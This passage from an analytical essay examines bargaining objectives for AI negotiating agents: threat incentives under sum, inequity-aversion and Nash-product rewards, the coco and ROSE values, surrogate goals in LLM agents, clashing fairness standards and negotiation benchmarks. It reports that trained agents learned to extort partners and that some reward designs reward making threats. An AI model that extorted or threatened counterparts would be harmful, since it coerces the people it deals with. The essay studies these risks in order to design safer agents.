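A selfish agent also has a reason to make threats that work. In a single negotiation it has no reason to carry them out, because it would lose 10 by attacking and gain nothing, so a counterpart that understands this can ignore the threat. In longer games, selfish training can produce effective pressure. Weis and colleagues froze one of their small networks after it had learned to adapt to its partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then trained a new selfish agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one.

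### Agents that maximise the sum

The two sides' payoffs total 100 if the agent gives in to the threat and −30 if it refuses, so an agent rewarded on the total concedes everything. It would also agree to any further payment, because a payment moves money between the sides without changing the total.

A lower weight on the counterpart's payoff limits the damage. Suppose the agent gives its own payoff a weight of 1 and the counterpart's a weight of β, and the counterpart demands a payment of *x* under the same threat. Paying changes the agent's reward by −*x* + β*x*, and refusing changes it by −20 − 10β. The agent therefore pays as long as *x* is no more than

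(20 + 10β) / (1 − β)

This limit is 20 for a selfish agent, 50 for β = 0.5 and 290 for β = 0.9, and there is no limit when β = 1. If the attack cost the counterpart 30 instead of 10, the agent with β = 0.5 would pay up to 70, because it also wants to spare the counterpart that loss. This is odd, since a threat that is more painful to carry out is usually less believable.

By the same arithmetic, an agent rewarded on the sum gains nothing from making threats when it is the stronger side, unless a threat pushes a stubborn counterpart into a more valuable deal. Carrying out a threat always lowers the sum, and a threat that only changes who gets what cannot raise it. In the game with books, hats and balls, one swap raised the total from 9 points to 13, so the agent would gain by threatening a player who refused the swap, provided the threat worked. Reciprocal agents rely on this kind of pressure,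 but they need a separate rule for punishing because punishing never raises the sum.

### Agents that dislike being behind

Inequity aversion can make an agent stand firm. If the agent gives in, it has 0 and is 100 behind, so with an envy weight of α its utility is −100α. If it refuses, it has −20 and is only 10 behind, so its utility is −20 − 10α. Refusing is better when

−20 − 10α > −100α, or α > 2/9

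The average person in the studies that Nunnari and Pozzi pooled had an α of 0.467, about twice what is needed. However, a counterpart can still profit from the threat by asking for only part of the 100. The table shows the smallest share of the 100 that the agent would accept in a final offer, first when refusing only means no deal and then when it also leads to the attack.

| Envy weight α | Smallest share without the threat | Smallest share with the threat |
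|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 0.467 | 24 | 11 |
| 1 | 33 | 23 |
| 5 | 45 | 39 |

Envy reduces the threat's value from 20 against a selfish agent to about 6 against one with an α of 5, but doesn't eliminate it.

Envy can also make an agent's own threats believable. An agent that is at least 10 behind can spend 10 on an attack that reduces its counterpart's payoff by 20, which closes the gap by 10. This changes its utility by −10 + 10α, so it gains if α is above 1. It would then carry out the attack even if nobody were watching and it had nothing more to win. An agent with an α between 2/9 and 1 would resist the demand for everything but would not gain from retaliating with this attack.

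Envy gives an agent a reason to attack only when it is behind its counterpart, so it supports threats to restore equality but not threats to get more than an equal share. An agent with little aversion to being ahead may still bluff to get more than half, as a selfish agent would.

The same preference explains the costly fines that Hughes and colleagues observed in the orchard game. *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (2009) reached a similar conclusion by simulating evolution. Its agents contributed to a group project and could pay to punish one another. None punished at the start, but costly punishment became common. Aversion to being behind was enough to produce it, without an aversion to being ahead.

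Some language models also punish unfairness, without any training on inequity aversion. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) let models pay to punish someone who had divided money unfairly between other people. Several did so more often than human participants when the division was very unequal. People punished less as the price rose, but DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair divisions almost regardless of the price, and Qwen-2.5 rarely punished at all. A bargaining agent that ignores the price of punishment would be hard to bully, but its principal would have to pay each time it punished someone.

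### The Nash product and the power to hurt

A threat moves the disagreement point, from which the Nash product measures both sides' gains. Let the parties divide 100, with disagreement payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂. If the first party gets *x*, the product is

(*x* − *d*₁)(100 − *x* − *d*₂)

As before, this is largest when the two gains are equal. Solving *x* − *d*₁ = 100 − *x* − *d*₂ gives

*x* = 50 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

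With no threats, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both 0 and each party gets 50. If the first party can make the second lose 20 without losing anything itself, *d*₂ becomes −20 and the split moves to 60/40. If the first party would also lose 10 by attacking, *d*₁ becomes −10 and the split is 55/45. In general, a party gains half the difference between the loss it can impose and the loss it would suffer in doing so, even if it never carries out the threat.

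If threats can improve a party's share this much, each party will choose its threat to get a larger share. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory to cover this. Each party first names the action it will take if negotiations fail. The payoffs from these actions become the disagreement point, and the parties then choose the deal with the highest product of gains over that point. When they can pay each other money, only the difference between the disagreement payoffs affects the split, so one party tries to maximize *d*₁ − *d*₂ and the other tries to minimize it. The choice of threats is therefore zero-sum, however much the parties may gain from a deal.

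Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give an example in which the first party picks a row and the second a column. Each cell shows the first party's payoff and then the second's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If each party maximizes only its own payoff, the first plays Up and gets 1, and the second plays Left and gets 5. Down is worse than Up for the first party whatever the second does, but it is useful as a threat because it would cut the second party's lead from 4 to 0. The parties can earn at most 6 together, so under Nash's theory they get 3 each, and the second party pays the first 2 not to play Down.

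Kohlberg and Neyman then make carrying out the threat worse for the first party, lowering its payoff for Down against Left from 0 to −1. The split becomes 2.5 and 3.5. They also apply the theory to corruption, asking how much a public official's power to grant building permits is worth.

A party can thus do worse under Nash's theory than if the two had never negotiated, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also points out. The second party got 5 when both acted alone but gets only 3 after agreeing to cooperate.

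### Where the reward code puts the disagreement point

A designer who rewards an agent with the Nash product must code a disagreement point. If that point is the outcome of the parties carrying out their threats, making threats raises the agent's reward by more than the change in the split. An even division of 100 scores 2,500 when measured from (0, 0). If the agent threatens to impose a loss of 20 on the other side at no loss to itself, the best deal gives each side a measured gain of 60, which scores 3,600. If the agent would also lose 10 by carrying out the threat, the gains are 65 each and the score is 4,225.

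The deal creates no extra value in either case. The score rises because having no deal has become worse, so an agent earns the highest reward by making failure as bad as possible for both sides. Its principal would prefer the threat that does less harm to their own side if carried out, which brings in 60 instead of 55.

Fixing the disagreement point in advance, at what each party would get by walking away, removes this incentive. The agent will then propose an even split no matter how dangerous the counterpart is. It might still threaten a counterpart that demanded more than half, because moving from a 90/10 split to an even one raises the product, but it would not use threats to get more than half for itself.

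An agent trained with a fixed disagreement point still does not learn to refuse threats. Suppose the counterpart makes a final demand for 99, backed by the attack. Accepting scores 99 × 1 = 99, while a failed negotiation scores 0 if the code is sensible, so the agent accepts. Nash's theory describes a split that both sides work out by the same rule, so it offers little protection against a counterpart that ignores the rule and can commit to its demand. The agent would need an additional policy for these demands, such as refusing them at random.

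### A value that counts threats

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a simple way to compute the split when the parties can pay each other. It divides any two-player game into a team game, in which both players receive the average of their payoffs, and a contest, in which each receives half the difference between its payoff and the other's. A player's cooperative-competitive or "coco" value is the best result available in the team game plus what the player can guarantee itself in the contest. For two players, this is the same as Nash's 1953 solution.

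Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. The table shows their daily profits, with the $3 vendor's first:

| | $1 vendor at the airport | $1 vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| $3 vendor at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
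| $3 vendor at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there, where the $3 vendor earns 300 and the $1 vendor earns 100. If the $1 vendor went to the airport, they could earn 680 together, an average of 340 each. In the contest, the $3 vendor can guarantee half of its 200 lead at the beach, or 100. The coco values are therefore 340 + 100 = 440 for the $3 vendor and 340 − 100 = 240 for the $1 vendor, and the $3 vendor pays the $1 vendor $160 a day to stay away from the beach.

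This looks reasonable, because the $1 vendor would have gone to the beach anyway. But if the $1 vendor could also spread a rumour that costs the $3 vendor $200 a day, at almost no cost to itself, the $3 vendor would lose its lead at the beach and the coco values would become about $340 each. The $1 vendor would gain $100 a day from being able to spread the rumour, even if it never did.

In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor objects that agents using the coco value would have a reason to keep inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. An option that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid earns its owner $500, even if the owner has no interest in using it.

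Kalai and Kalai proved that the coco value is the only rule that meets five conditions. Diffractor faults the condition that a player never loses by having more options. Kalai and Kalai defend it by arguing that an arbiter should not punish players for revealing what they can do. Diffractor's counterexample is a game of Chicken in which one car has no steering wheel, so the other driver sensibly swerves. Adding a steering wheel gives the first driver another option but leaves them worse off, because the other driver can now demand that they take turns swerving.

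### Rules that try to ignore threats

Diffractor first suggested using a fallback in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other is doing, and then evenly splitting the gain beyond that fallback. The vendors' fallback is to meet at the beach with no rumours, so they get 440 and 240 whether or not the rumour is available.

Many games have several fallbacks that fit this rule, some better for one side and some for the other, and the post gives no principled way to choose between them. A commenter adds that the parties would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining so that they really would choose a nasty fallback. This is a practical concern for trained agents, since a principal could train its agent to enjoy spreading rumours.

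Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), is the average of two results, one with each party moving first. The first mover commits to an action and gives the other party just enough to cooperate, which is what that party could have earned by looking after itself. The other party then offers to switch to the best joint plan, guarantees the first mover what it already had, and keeps the rest.

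If the $3 vendor moves first, it commits to the beach. The $1 vendor could earn 100 there or 80 at the airport, so the $3 vendor pays it 20 to go to the airport and keeps 580. If the $1 vendor moves first, it also commits to the beach. The $3 vendor could earn 300 there or 240 at the airport, so the $1 vendor would pay it 60 to go to the airport and keep 140. The $3 vendor then guarantees the $1 vendor 140 in return for swapping places, and keeps 540 of their combined 680. Averaged over the two orders, the $3 vendor gets 560 and the $1 vendor gets 120.

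| Rule | Without the rumour | With the rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Coco value | 440 and 240 | 340 and 340 |
| Even split from a threat-free fallback | 440 and 240 | 440 and 240 |
| ROSE value | 560 and 120 | 560 and 120 |

The rumour doesn't help under the ROSE value because it hurts the $3 vendor equally wherever that vendor goes. It lowers the amount needed to get the $3 vendor to cooperate, but lowers the total profit by the same amount.

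A rumour is more effective if it depends on what the victim does. Suppose the $1 vendor commits to spreading it only if the $3 vendor comes to the beach. The $3 vendor would then go to the airport without being paid, and the $1 vendor's result from moving first rises from 140 to 200. The ROSE values become 530 and 150. Making the rumour ten times as damaging adds nothing, because the $3 vendor already stays away. Under the ROSE value, the benefit of a threat therefore depends on what it wins for the threatener, not on how much it hurts the victim. This is why Diffractor calls the rule threat-resistant rather than threat-proof.

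This resistance disadvantages the weaker party. The $1 vendor would earn 100 with no agreement, and the ROSE value gives it only 20 of the 280 that cooperation adds. Going to the beach was a legitimate outside option, not a threat. But threats and legitimate options are often hard to tell apart, and a rule that gives less weight to the power to hurt can also give less weight to a legitimate option.

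### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have measured threats in bargaining agents trained on the sum, on inequity aversion or on the Nash product. The predictions above follow from the formulas, and trained agents often depart from the formula their designers had in mind. In most of the recent language-model experiments, an agent can harm the other side only by refusing a deal. Liu and colleagues found that their buyer, trained on its own payoff, still got good prices from sellers with hostile personas, where general-purpose reasoning models often collapsed, but a hostile manner is different from a threat to inflict a loss.

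Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing threats directly in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person whom a language model is advising. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive directory listing or face damaging rumours. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and counted how often the model gave in.

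The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old and had no special training on fairness or joint welfare. In early trials, some seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions to correct both habits, so the final rates are weak evidence of how the models would behave by default.

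A surrogate goal is meant to make failed threats harmless to the principal. The principal gives its agent something to treat as a loss that the principal itself does not mind. Here the agent learned to treat a threat to burn money like a threat to spend the same money hurting the principal. In the example with a surplus of 100, the counterpart could threaten to burn 10, and the agent would respond as if its side stood to lose 20. The split would still be 55/45, but if the talks failed, the counterpart would burn its own 10 without harming the principal.

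Simply explaining this to the models worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and answers the translation in a fresh conversation. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

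A surrogate goal can work alongside any of the objectives because it doesn't change how willing the agent is to concede. For the same reason, it doesn't help an agent that concedes too much. It also works only if the counterpart believes the goal is real, and a counterpart that doesn't can still make the ordinary threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, plans to develop evaluations for surrogate goals and related methods.

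Researchers could test the trained objectives by adding one move to an existing bargaining simulation, an attack that lowers the attacker's payoff and lowers the target's payoff more. Varying the attacker's loss would distinguish the objectives. As that loss grows, an agent that gives the counterpart's payoff a weight between 0 and 1 should concede more, an envious agent should concede less, and a selfish agent that believes the threat should concede the same amount.

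## Which fairness standard to encode

Two agents that want to be fair and make no threats can still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about what is fair. Suppose a publisher and an author can sign one of two contracts. The lopsided contract is worth 4 to the publisher and 1 to the author, written (4, 1). The even contract is worth (2, 2). If they sign nothing, both get 0. They can choose between the contracts by lottery, but they can't pay each other.

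The payoffs add up to 5 under the lopsided contract and 4 under the even one, so an agent that maximises the sum will propose the lopsided contract. An agent that maximises the smaller of the two payoffs will propose the even one. An agent that maximises the Nash product will propose a lottery between them. If the lopsided contract has probability *q*, the publisher gets 2 + 2*q* on average and the author gets 2 − *q*. The product of these averages is 4 + 2*q* − 2*q*², which is highest at *q* = 1/2. The agent will therefore propose a coin toss, which gives the publisher 3 and the author 1.5 on average.

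Payments between the parties would remove the conflict. If the payoffs were in money, the publisher could sign the lopsided contract and give the author 1.5, leaving each with 2.5, and no other arrangement would have a higher sum, minimum or product. The choice of standard matters most when the parties cannot compensate each other.

### Four standards compared

Economists call the rule that maximises the smaller gain the egalitarian standard. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another standard, based on the most each party could gain, which here is 4 for the publisher and 2 for the author. The Kalai–Smorodinsky standard selects the Pareto-optimal outcome that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum. The coin toss gives each party three quarters, so in this example the standard selects the same outcome as the Nash product.

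The four standards differ on scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which are two of Nash's conditions, and on monotonicity:

| | Sum | Egalitarian | Nash product | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Partly |

A scale-invariant standard gives the same result whatever units each side uses. Suppose the author's agent uses units half as large, so the contracts become (4, 2) and (2, 4). The Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard still favour the coin toss. The egalitarian standard now favours it too, and both contracts sum to 6. The dispute over these contracts therefore depends entirely on whether one of the author's points is worth as much as one of the publisher's.

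If a fairness standard isn't scale-invariant, a counterpart can gain by inflating or deflating all the numbers it reports. An author who triples them will get the even contract from an agent that maximises the sum. A publisher who halves them will get the coin toss from an egalitarian agent, which raises the publisher's average payoff from 2 to 3. Scaling doesn't work on the other two standards, although other lies do.

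Without independence of irrelevant alternatives, a deal that nobody chooses can still affect the result. Suppose the publisher adds a third contract, worth 5 to itself and nothing to the author. The coin toss still has the highest Nash product, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky result moves to about (3.33, 1.33) because the publisher's best case is now 5. A counterpart can therefore gain by proposing extravagant deals that nobody expects to sign. Supporters of the standard reply that a party who gives up a better best case has conceded more and deserves something for it.

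Monotonicity means that improving a possible deal never leaves anyone worse off. Suppose the author's agent finds a clause that raises the author's payoff under the lopsided contract from 1 to 1.2. Maximising the Nash product then gives that contract a 75 per cent chance, and the author's average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so the agent would have done better not to reveal the clause. Maximising the sum also violates monotonicity. If the even contract improved to (2, 3.5), it would have the highest sum, and the publisher's payoff would drop from 4 to 2.

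Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, the author's new clause would help both sides. But the standard is monotonic only while each side's best case stays the same. If the lopsided contract improved to (8, 1), the author's average payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1.4.

### Whether payoffs can be compared

Adding two people's payoffs assumes that a point means the same for both of them, and economists have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) sets out how the answer affects which rules are possible. If a rule can use only each person's ranking of three or more options, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that it cannot do all three of the following: respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that this limitation changes once some comparisons between people are possible.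 John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum whose weights express the comparison, and the paper places Nash's solution in between.

The Nash product compares each party's gain with that party's own alternatives, which avoids comparing people with each other. Moving from the even contract to the lopsided one doubles the publisher's gain and halves the author's, so both contracts have a product of 4. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes this as making trade-offs between people without comparing them. The Nash product requires a benchmark from which to measure gains, such as the disagreement point, whereas the sum needs a common unit but no benchmark. In the formal terms of *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Nash welfare does not depend on each person's scale, while the sum does not depend on each person's zero point.

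Ignoring scale can also discard useful information. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) considers two people bargaining over an indivisible item. Suppose it is worth $90 to one and $10 to the other. Under scale invariance, this is the same problem as if both valued it at $50, and a coin toss is a reasonable answer. But if the figures are real valuations, giving the item to the person who values it at $90 creates more value. The sum of utilities is then the ordinary economic surplus, and the paper defends using the sum on those grounds.

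*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues that the most widely studied ways of combining people's preferences all add up utilities and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. One such rule rescales each party's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. With the publisher and the author, this counts each of the author's points twice as much as each of the publisher's. On this view, a designer who refuses to compare people's utilities has still chosen how to weigh them against each other.

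Dollars are a reasonable common unit for two companies bargaining over profits, but an agent that bargains over working hours or a child's schooling has no such unit and must estimate what each outcome is worth to each person. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) points out that people, and language models acting for them, may be able to identify a preferred outcome but not put a number on it. If their numbers stretch some parts of the scale more than others, even the Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard can favour one side. Suppose a model records the author's payoffs of 1 and 2 as 1 and 4. Maximising the Nash product then gives the lopsided contract only a one-in-six chance instead of one in two. The paper instead proposes a mediator that needs only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal.

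### Needs, contributions and outside options

All four standards depend only on the parties' payoffs. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) identifies this as an assumption of the whole bargaining approach. If two deals give the parties the same payoffs, the rule must treat the deals alike. Who needs the money more, or who did the work, makes no difference unless the designer builds it into the payoffs.

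Ignoring contributions can discourage people from making them. Suppose a seller could spend 60 on developing a product that would create a surplus of 100. By the time negotiation begins, the seller has spent the 60 and cannot recover it, so it does not affect the disagreement point. An equal split gives the seller 50, a loss of 10 overall. A seller who expects this will not develop the product, and the two sides will miss out on a combined net gain of 40.

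People also disagree about whether outside options should affect the price. In the sale where a second shop offers the same good for 160, splitting the gains over no deal equally gives a price of 130. The buyer is then 70 better off than if they bought nothing, and the seller gains 30. Someone who thinks both should benefit equally from the sale itself would set the price at 150, which the buyer would still prefer to the second shop's price. The argument for 130 is that the buyer has a real alternative and should not have to share its value. Critics can reply that people often have poor alternatives because they are poor, and that this standard would give a job applicant with no other offers a lower salary for the same work.

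Even so, an equal split is easy for both sides to check, and neither can get more by exaggerating its needs or efforts. A designer could give one side's gain more weight in the Nash product, so that that side received 60 of a surplus of 100, but the parties would then have to agree on the weights.

Language-model agents already show some of this ambiguity. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), agents for automated vehicles bargained with agents for human-driven vehicles over road space. When only one side's agent had a fairness objective, the agreement rate differed by 28.9 percentage points depending on which side it was. When the agents had no background knowledge about traffic, the difference fell to 15.6 points. The paper suggests that agents with this knowledge may interpret fairness as allowing for different safety needs, rather than as simply giving up space.

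### Agents that disagree about fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents follow different standards. They define a bargaining problem as a game with several stable, Pareto-optimal outcomes over which the parties' preferences conflict. Some of these problems have an obvious solution. If two contracts are worth (3, 2) and (2, 3) to the parties, every impartial standard would accept a coin toss. Impartiality can also rule out unreasonable demands. If the options are (15, 10) and (1, 11), swapping the parties turns (1, 11) into (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10), so no impartial standard can prefer (1, 11). Choosing between contracts worth (4, 1) and (2, 2) is harder because a reasonable principle supports each.

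The researchers used four games, each played over many rounds. Two of them, the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, had a single obvious way to cooperate. In Coins, it was to leave the other player's coins alone. The other two games were bargaining problems. In one, each player chose one of two options every round. If they chose the same option, they got (4, 1) or (2, 2), depending on the option. Otherwise they got nothing. The other was a new version of Coins with two kinds of coin. Players could collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and a "disagreement coin" only if it was their own colour. Always sharing the cooperation coins gave the highest total but benefited one player more. A fairer arrangement let the other player occasionally take a disagreement coin.

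They trained agents with two methods. The first was Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat method, changed so that the cooperative policy could maximise any welfare function. One version maximised the sum of the players' rewards, and another maximised that sum minus a penalty for unequal running scores. They also made the punishing policy harsher by training it to minimise the other player's reward. The second method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. Each update to an agent's policy accounts for its effect on what the opponent learns next.

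To avoid favouring one standard, Stastny and colleagues gave each pair of agents its highest score under any of the standards. A score of 1 means the outcome was ideal under at least one standard, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coins, agents generally cooperated in cross-play as well as in self-play. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse with a separately trained partner that had the same welfare function, and much worse when the partner's welfare function was different. LOLA agents weren't given a standard, but those from different training runs also failed to coordinate in the two-option game because the runs had settled on different outcomes.

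In the two-option game, one tit-for-tat agent kept choosing the option worth (4, 1) and the other the option worth (2, 2), so both earned nothing. Neither agent treated the mismatch as cheating, and neither had any other way to respond to it.

In the new version of Coins, the agents punished each other. For an agent trained on the sum, the cooperative policy is to share every cooperation coin. A partner with the fairer standard gains by departing from that policy when it takes a disagreement coin. The tit-for-tat method records such gains as defection and does not distinguish a different fairness standard from exploitation. The punishing agent then waits instead of collecting coins, so its partner cannot collect any cooperation coins either.

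These experiments used small networks and gave each agent full knowledge of the other's rewards, which real negotiators rarely have. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including those in which agents trained on the sum learned the even outcome instead. No published experiment appears to have repeated the test with language models trained on different welfare functions.

### Agents with more than one standard

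Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several standards. Such an agent starts with one of them. If its partner's moves fit another standard on its list, it picks a standard from the list again at random. It punishes only moves that fit none of them. The table gives the scores in the new version of Coins:

| First player's standard | Second player: sum | Second player: fairer standard | Second player: either |
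|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Fairer standard | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first player insisted on the sum and the second on the fairer standard, the pair scored only 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 if the second player accepted either standard, and to 0.91 if the first did. When the players swapped standards, the pair scored 0.92, probably because each player then followed the standard that favoured its partner, so neither had anything to punish.

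The disadvantage of flexibility is that an agent open to two standards ends up with the one that its less flexible counterpart prefers. If the publisher and the author repeatedly choose between their two contracts, their agents' average payoffs per round are roughly as follows, ignoring rounds lost while flexible agents adjust:

| | Author's agent insists on the even contract | Author's agent accepts either |
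|---|---|---|
| Publisher's agent insists on the lopsided contract | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Publisher's agent accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is another game of Chicken. Each principal gains from an inflexible agent if the other side's agent is flexible, but both get nothing if both agents are inflexible. With these payoffs, an inflexible agent is the better choice only if the other side's agent is flexible more than two thirds of the time.

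A better algorithm cannot remove this trade-off. If the author's agent insists on the even contract and nobody can exploit it, the publisher must be unable to get more than 2 by holding out for the lopsided contract. Likewise, the author must be unable to get more than 1 from an unexploitable publisher's agent that insists on the lopsided contract. When these two agents meet, the publisher can therefore get at most 2 and the author at most 1. Compared with either contract, this is worse for one side and no better for the other. They would get the same result by signing each contract a third of the time and neither otherwise. Any agent that does better against a counterpart with a different standard gives that counterpart a reason to insist on its own standard.

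The limit of (2, 1) holds even if the agents can talk. Without some method for handling disagreement, they can do much worse, like the agents that earned nothing in the two-option game. Yudkowsky proposed one such method, random refusals. In *Cooperative Oracles*, two players may not need to refuse if their sets of fair outcomes overlap.

### Ways to settle on a standard

Developers could avoid much of this by agreeing on a convention before they know which side of each negotiation their agents will be on. Otherwise, a publisher would favour the sum and an author the egalitarian standard. A company that expected to be in each position half the time would average 2.5 with the sum, 2.25 with the Nash product and 2 with the egalitarian standard, so it would choose the sum, but someone who will always be the author has no reason to accept that argument.

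People already have fairness conventions that agents may need to respect. In the chip-trading experiment by Qian and colleagues, people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. Programs that calculated the most profitable offers captured more surplus, but their offers were often rejected, which could be a disadvantage if the same parties had to trade again. A fairness convention doesn't settle disputes over facts, such as what the good is worth.

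Another option, suggested by Stastny and colleagues, is to train agents to deliberate about which principles to use, such as whether scale invariance matters in the case at hand. Language models can at least hold such a discussion. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), agents built on open models each argued from a different ethical framework about how to allocate scarce resources. The paper scored the results with a separate measure for each framework, such as expected survival for utilitarians and the outcome of the worst-off person for followers of the philosopher John Rawls. But for a publisher and an author, a discussion about principles is also a negotiation over money, and an agent that is easy to persuade will lose it in the same way as an agent that accepts any standard.

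The principal could choose the standard instead. This respects the principal's wishes, but principals will tend to choose whatever favours them, and many will never change the default. Current language models often default to maximising the sum of utilities. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to divide goods between people. Every model tended to maximise total utility when the prompt asked for the "most desirable" allocation, or even for one "acceptable by all". Asking for a fair allocation changed the models' answers, but those answers seldom matched what people preferred.

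*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found a similar tendency when 20 models assigned tasks to members of a simulated community. Most put productivity first and accepted severe inequality. Their choices were also easy to shift, for instance by limiting the length of their answers or adding social pressure. Without an explicit standard, an author's agent might therefore argue for the lopsided contract.

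Law can limit the choice of fairness standard but doesn't settle it. A rule that guaranteed the author at least 1.2 on average would forbid signing the lopsided contract outright, but it would allow any lottery that gave that contract up to an 80 per cent chance. Ordinary code can enforce such limits while the agent is running, though someone still has to decide what the code should enforce. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that enforcement in code is necessary because a training reward cannot reliably make an agent comply. Its main evidence is that different training methods have produced very different degrees of fairness, including in experiments by Lewis and colleagues and by Chawla and colleagues. That is a good reason to add a check, but it doesn't prove that training can never work.

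### Whether the choice changes the verdict

When researchers have scored the same negotiations by several standards, the results have mostly agreed. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran a benchmark in which six parties negotiate five issues in a construction project. Each deal was worth up to 100 points to each party, and the researchers tracked the sum, minimum and product of the six payoffs during the talks. The sum tended to fall over time with Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, but rose with a stronger one. The minimum and product largely followed the same pattern, so the group's gains did not come at one party's expense.

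The choice of game mattered far more. Mistral-Small reached an acceptable deal in 80 per cent of attempts at the basic game, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-4o mini. In another game from the same benchmark, Mistral-Small never reached one, while GPT-4o mini's rate was again 55 per cent. The study's product also differs from the Nash product because it multiplies the parties' full payoffs instead of their gains over the worst terms they would accept.

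AgenticPay, the benchmark by Liu, Gu and colleagues, provides a similar comparison for buyers and sellers. The first three columns of figures score each model's deals by the sum, the smaller and the product of the two sides' shares of the possible surplus. The last column recalculates the product for the same deals on the assumption that terms other than price bring diminishing returns:

| Model | Sum | Minimum | Product | Product with diminishing returns |
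|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.54 | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.29 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.042 |

The top three models keep the same order whether they are ranked by the sum, the minimum or the product. Only the bottom two swap places, and their minimums and products are almost equal. Changing how the benchmark values the terms of a deal has a larger effect, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 then overtakes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For ranking these models, accurately measuring what each side wants matters more than the choice of standard.

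Both studies used the standards only to score the negotiations, whereas the agents in the 2021 experiments acted on them. The agreement between the scores may also reflect how much value the models wasted. In AgenticPay, the average deal left at least a third of the possible surplus unclaimed, and such wasteful deals tend to score badly by any standard. For example, a contract worth (1.5, 0.8) is worse than both (4, 1) and (2, 2) by sum, minimum or product. As agents get better at finding efficient deals, more of their choices will be like the one between (4, 1) and (2, 2), where the standards conflict.

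## Whether the principal loses an advocate

Someone who sends an agent to negotiate for them usually expects it to take their side. That expectation is the basis of an objection to agents that care about the counterpart's payoff:

1. A principal who delegates a negotiation expects loyalty.
2. An agent that values both sides' gains equally will give up the principal's money whenever the counterpart would gain more than the principal loses.
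3. Such an agent is a mediator, so the principal has no representative.

### Loyalty and the principal's money

The law supports the first premise. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. A human agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority granted, keep the principal's confidences, and be candid and diligent.

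An agent can be loyal in this sense without getting the most money. If a seller wants their flat to go to a young family at a fair price, an agent that arranges this is loyal. The objection is strongest when a developer has built in a concern for the counterpart that the principal never asked for.

The second premise holds for an agent rewarded on the sum. Suppose the seller in the sale with limits of 100 and 200 could deliver a week early, which would cost the seller 30 and be worth 50 to the buyer. A selfish agent for the seller would offer this for an extra charge of up to 50. An agent rewarded on the sum would also arrange early delivery, because it raises the total by 20, but it would have no reason to charge for it, so the seller could lose 30.

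An agent that maximises the Nash product would do better for the seller, raising the price from 150 to 190 so that each side gained 60 instead of 50. This agent gives up the chance of winning more than half the surplus, but it still secures a gain for the seller.

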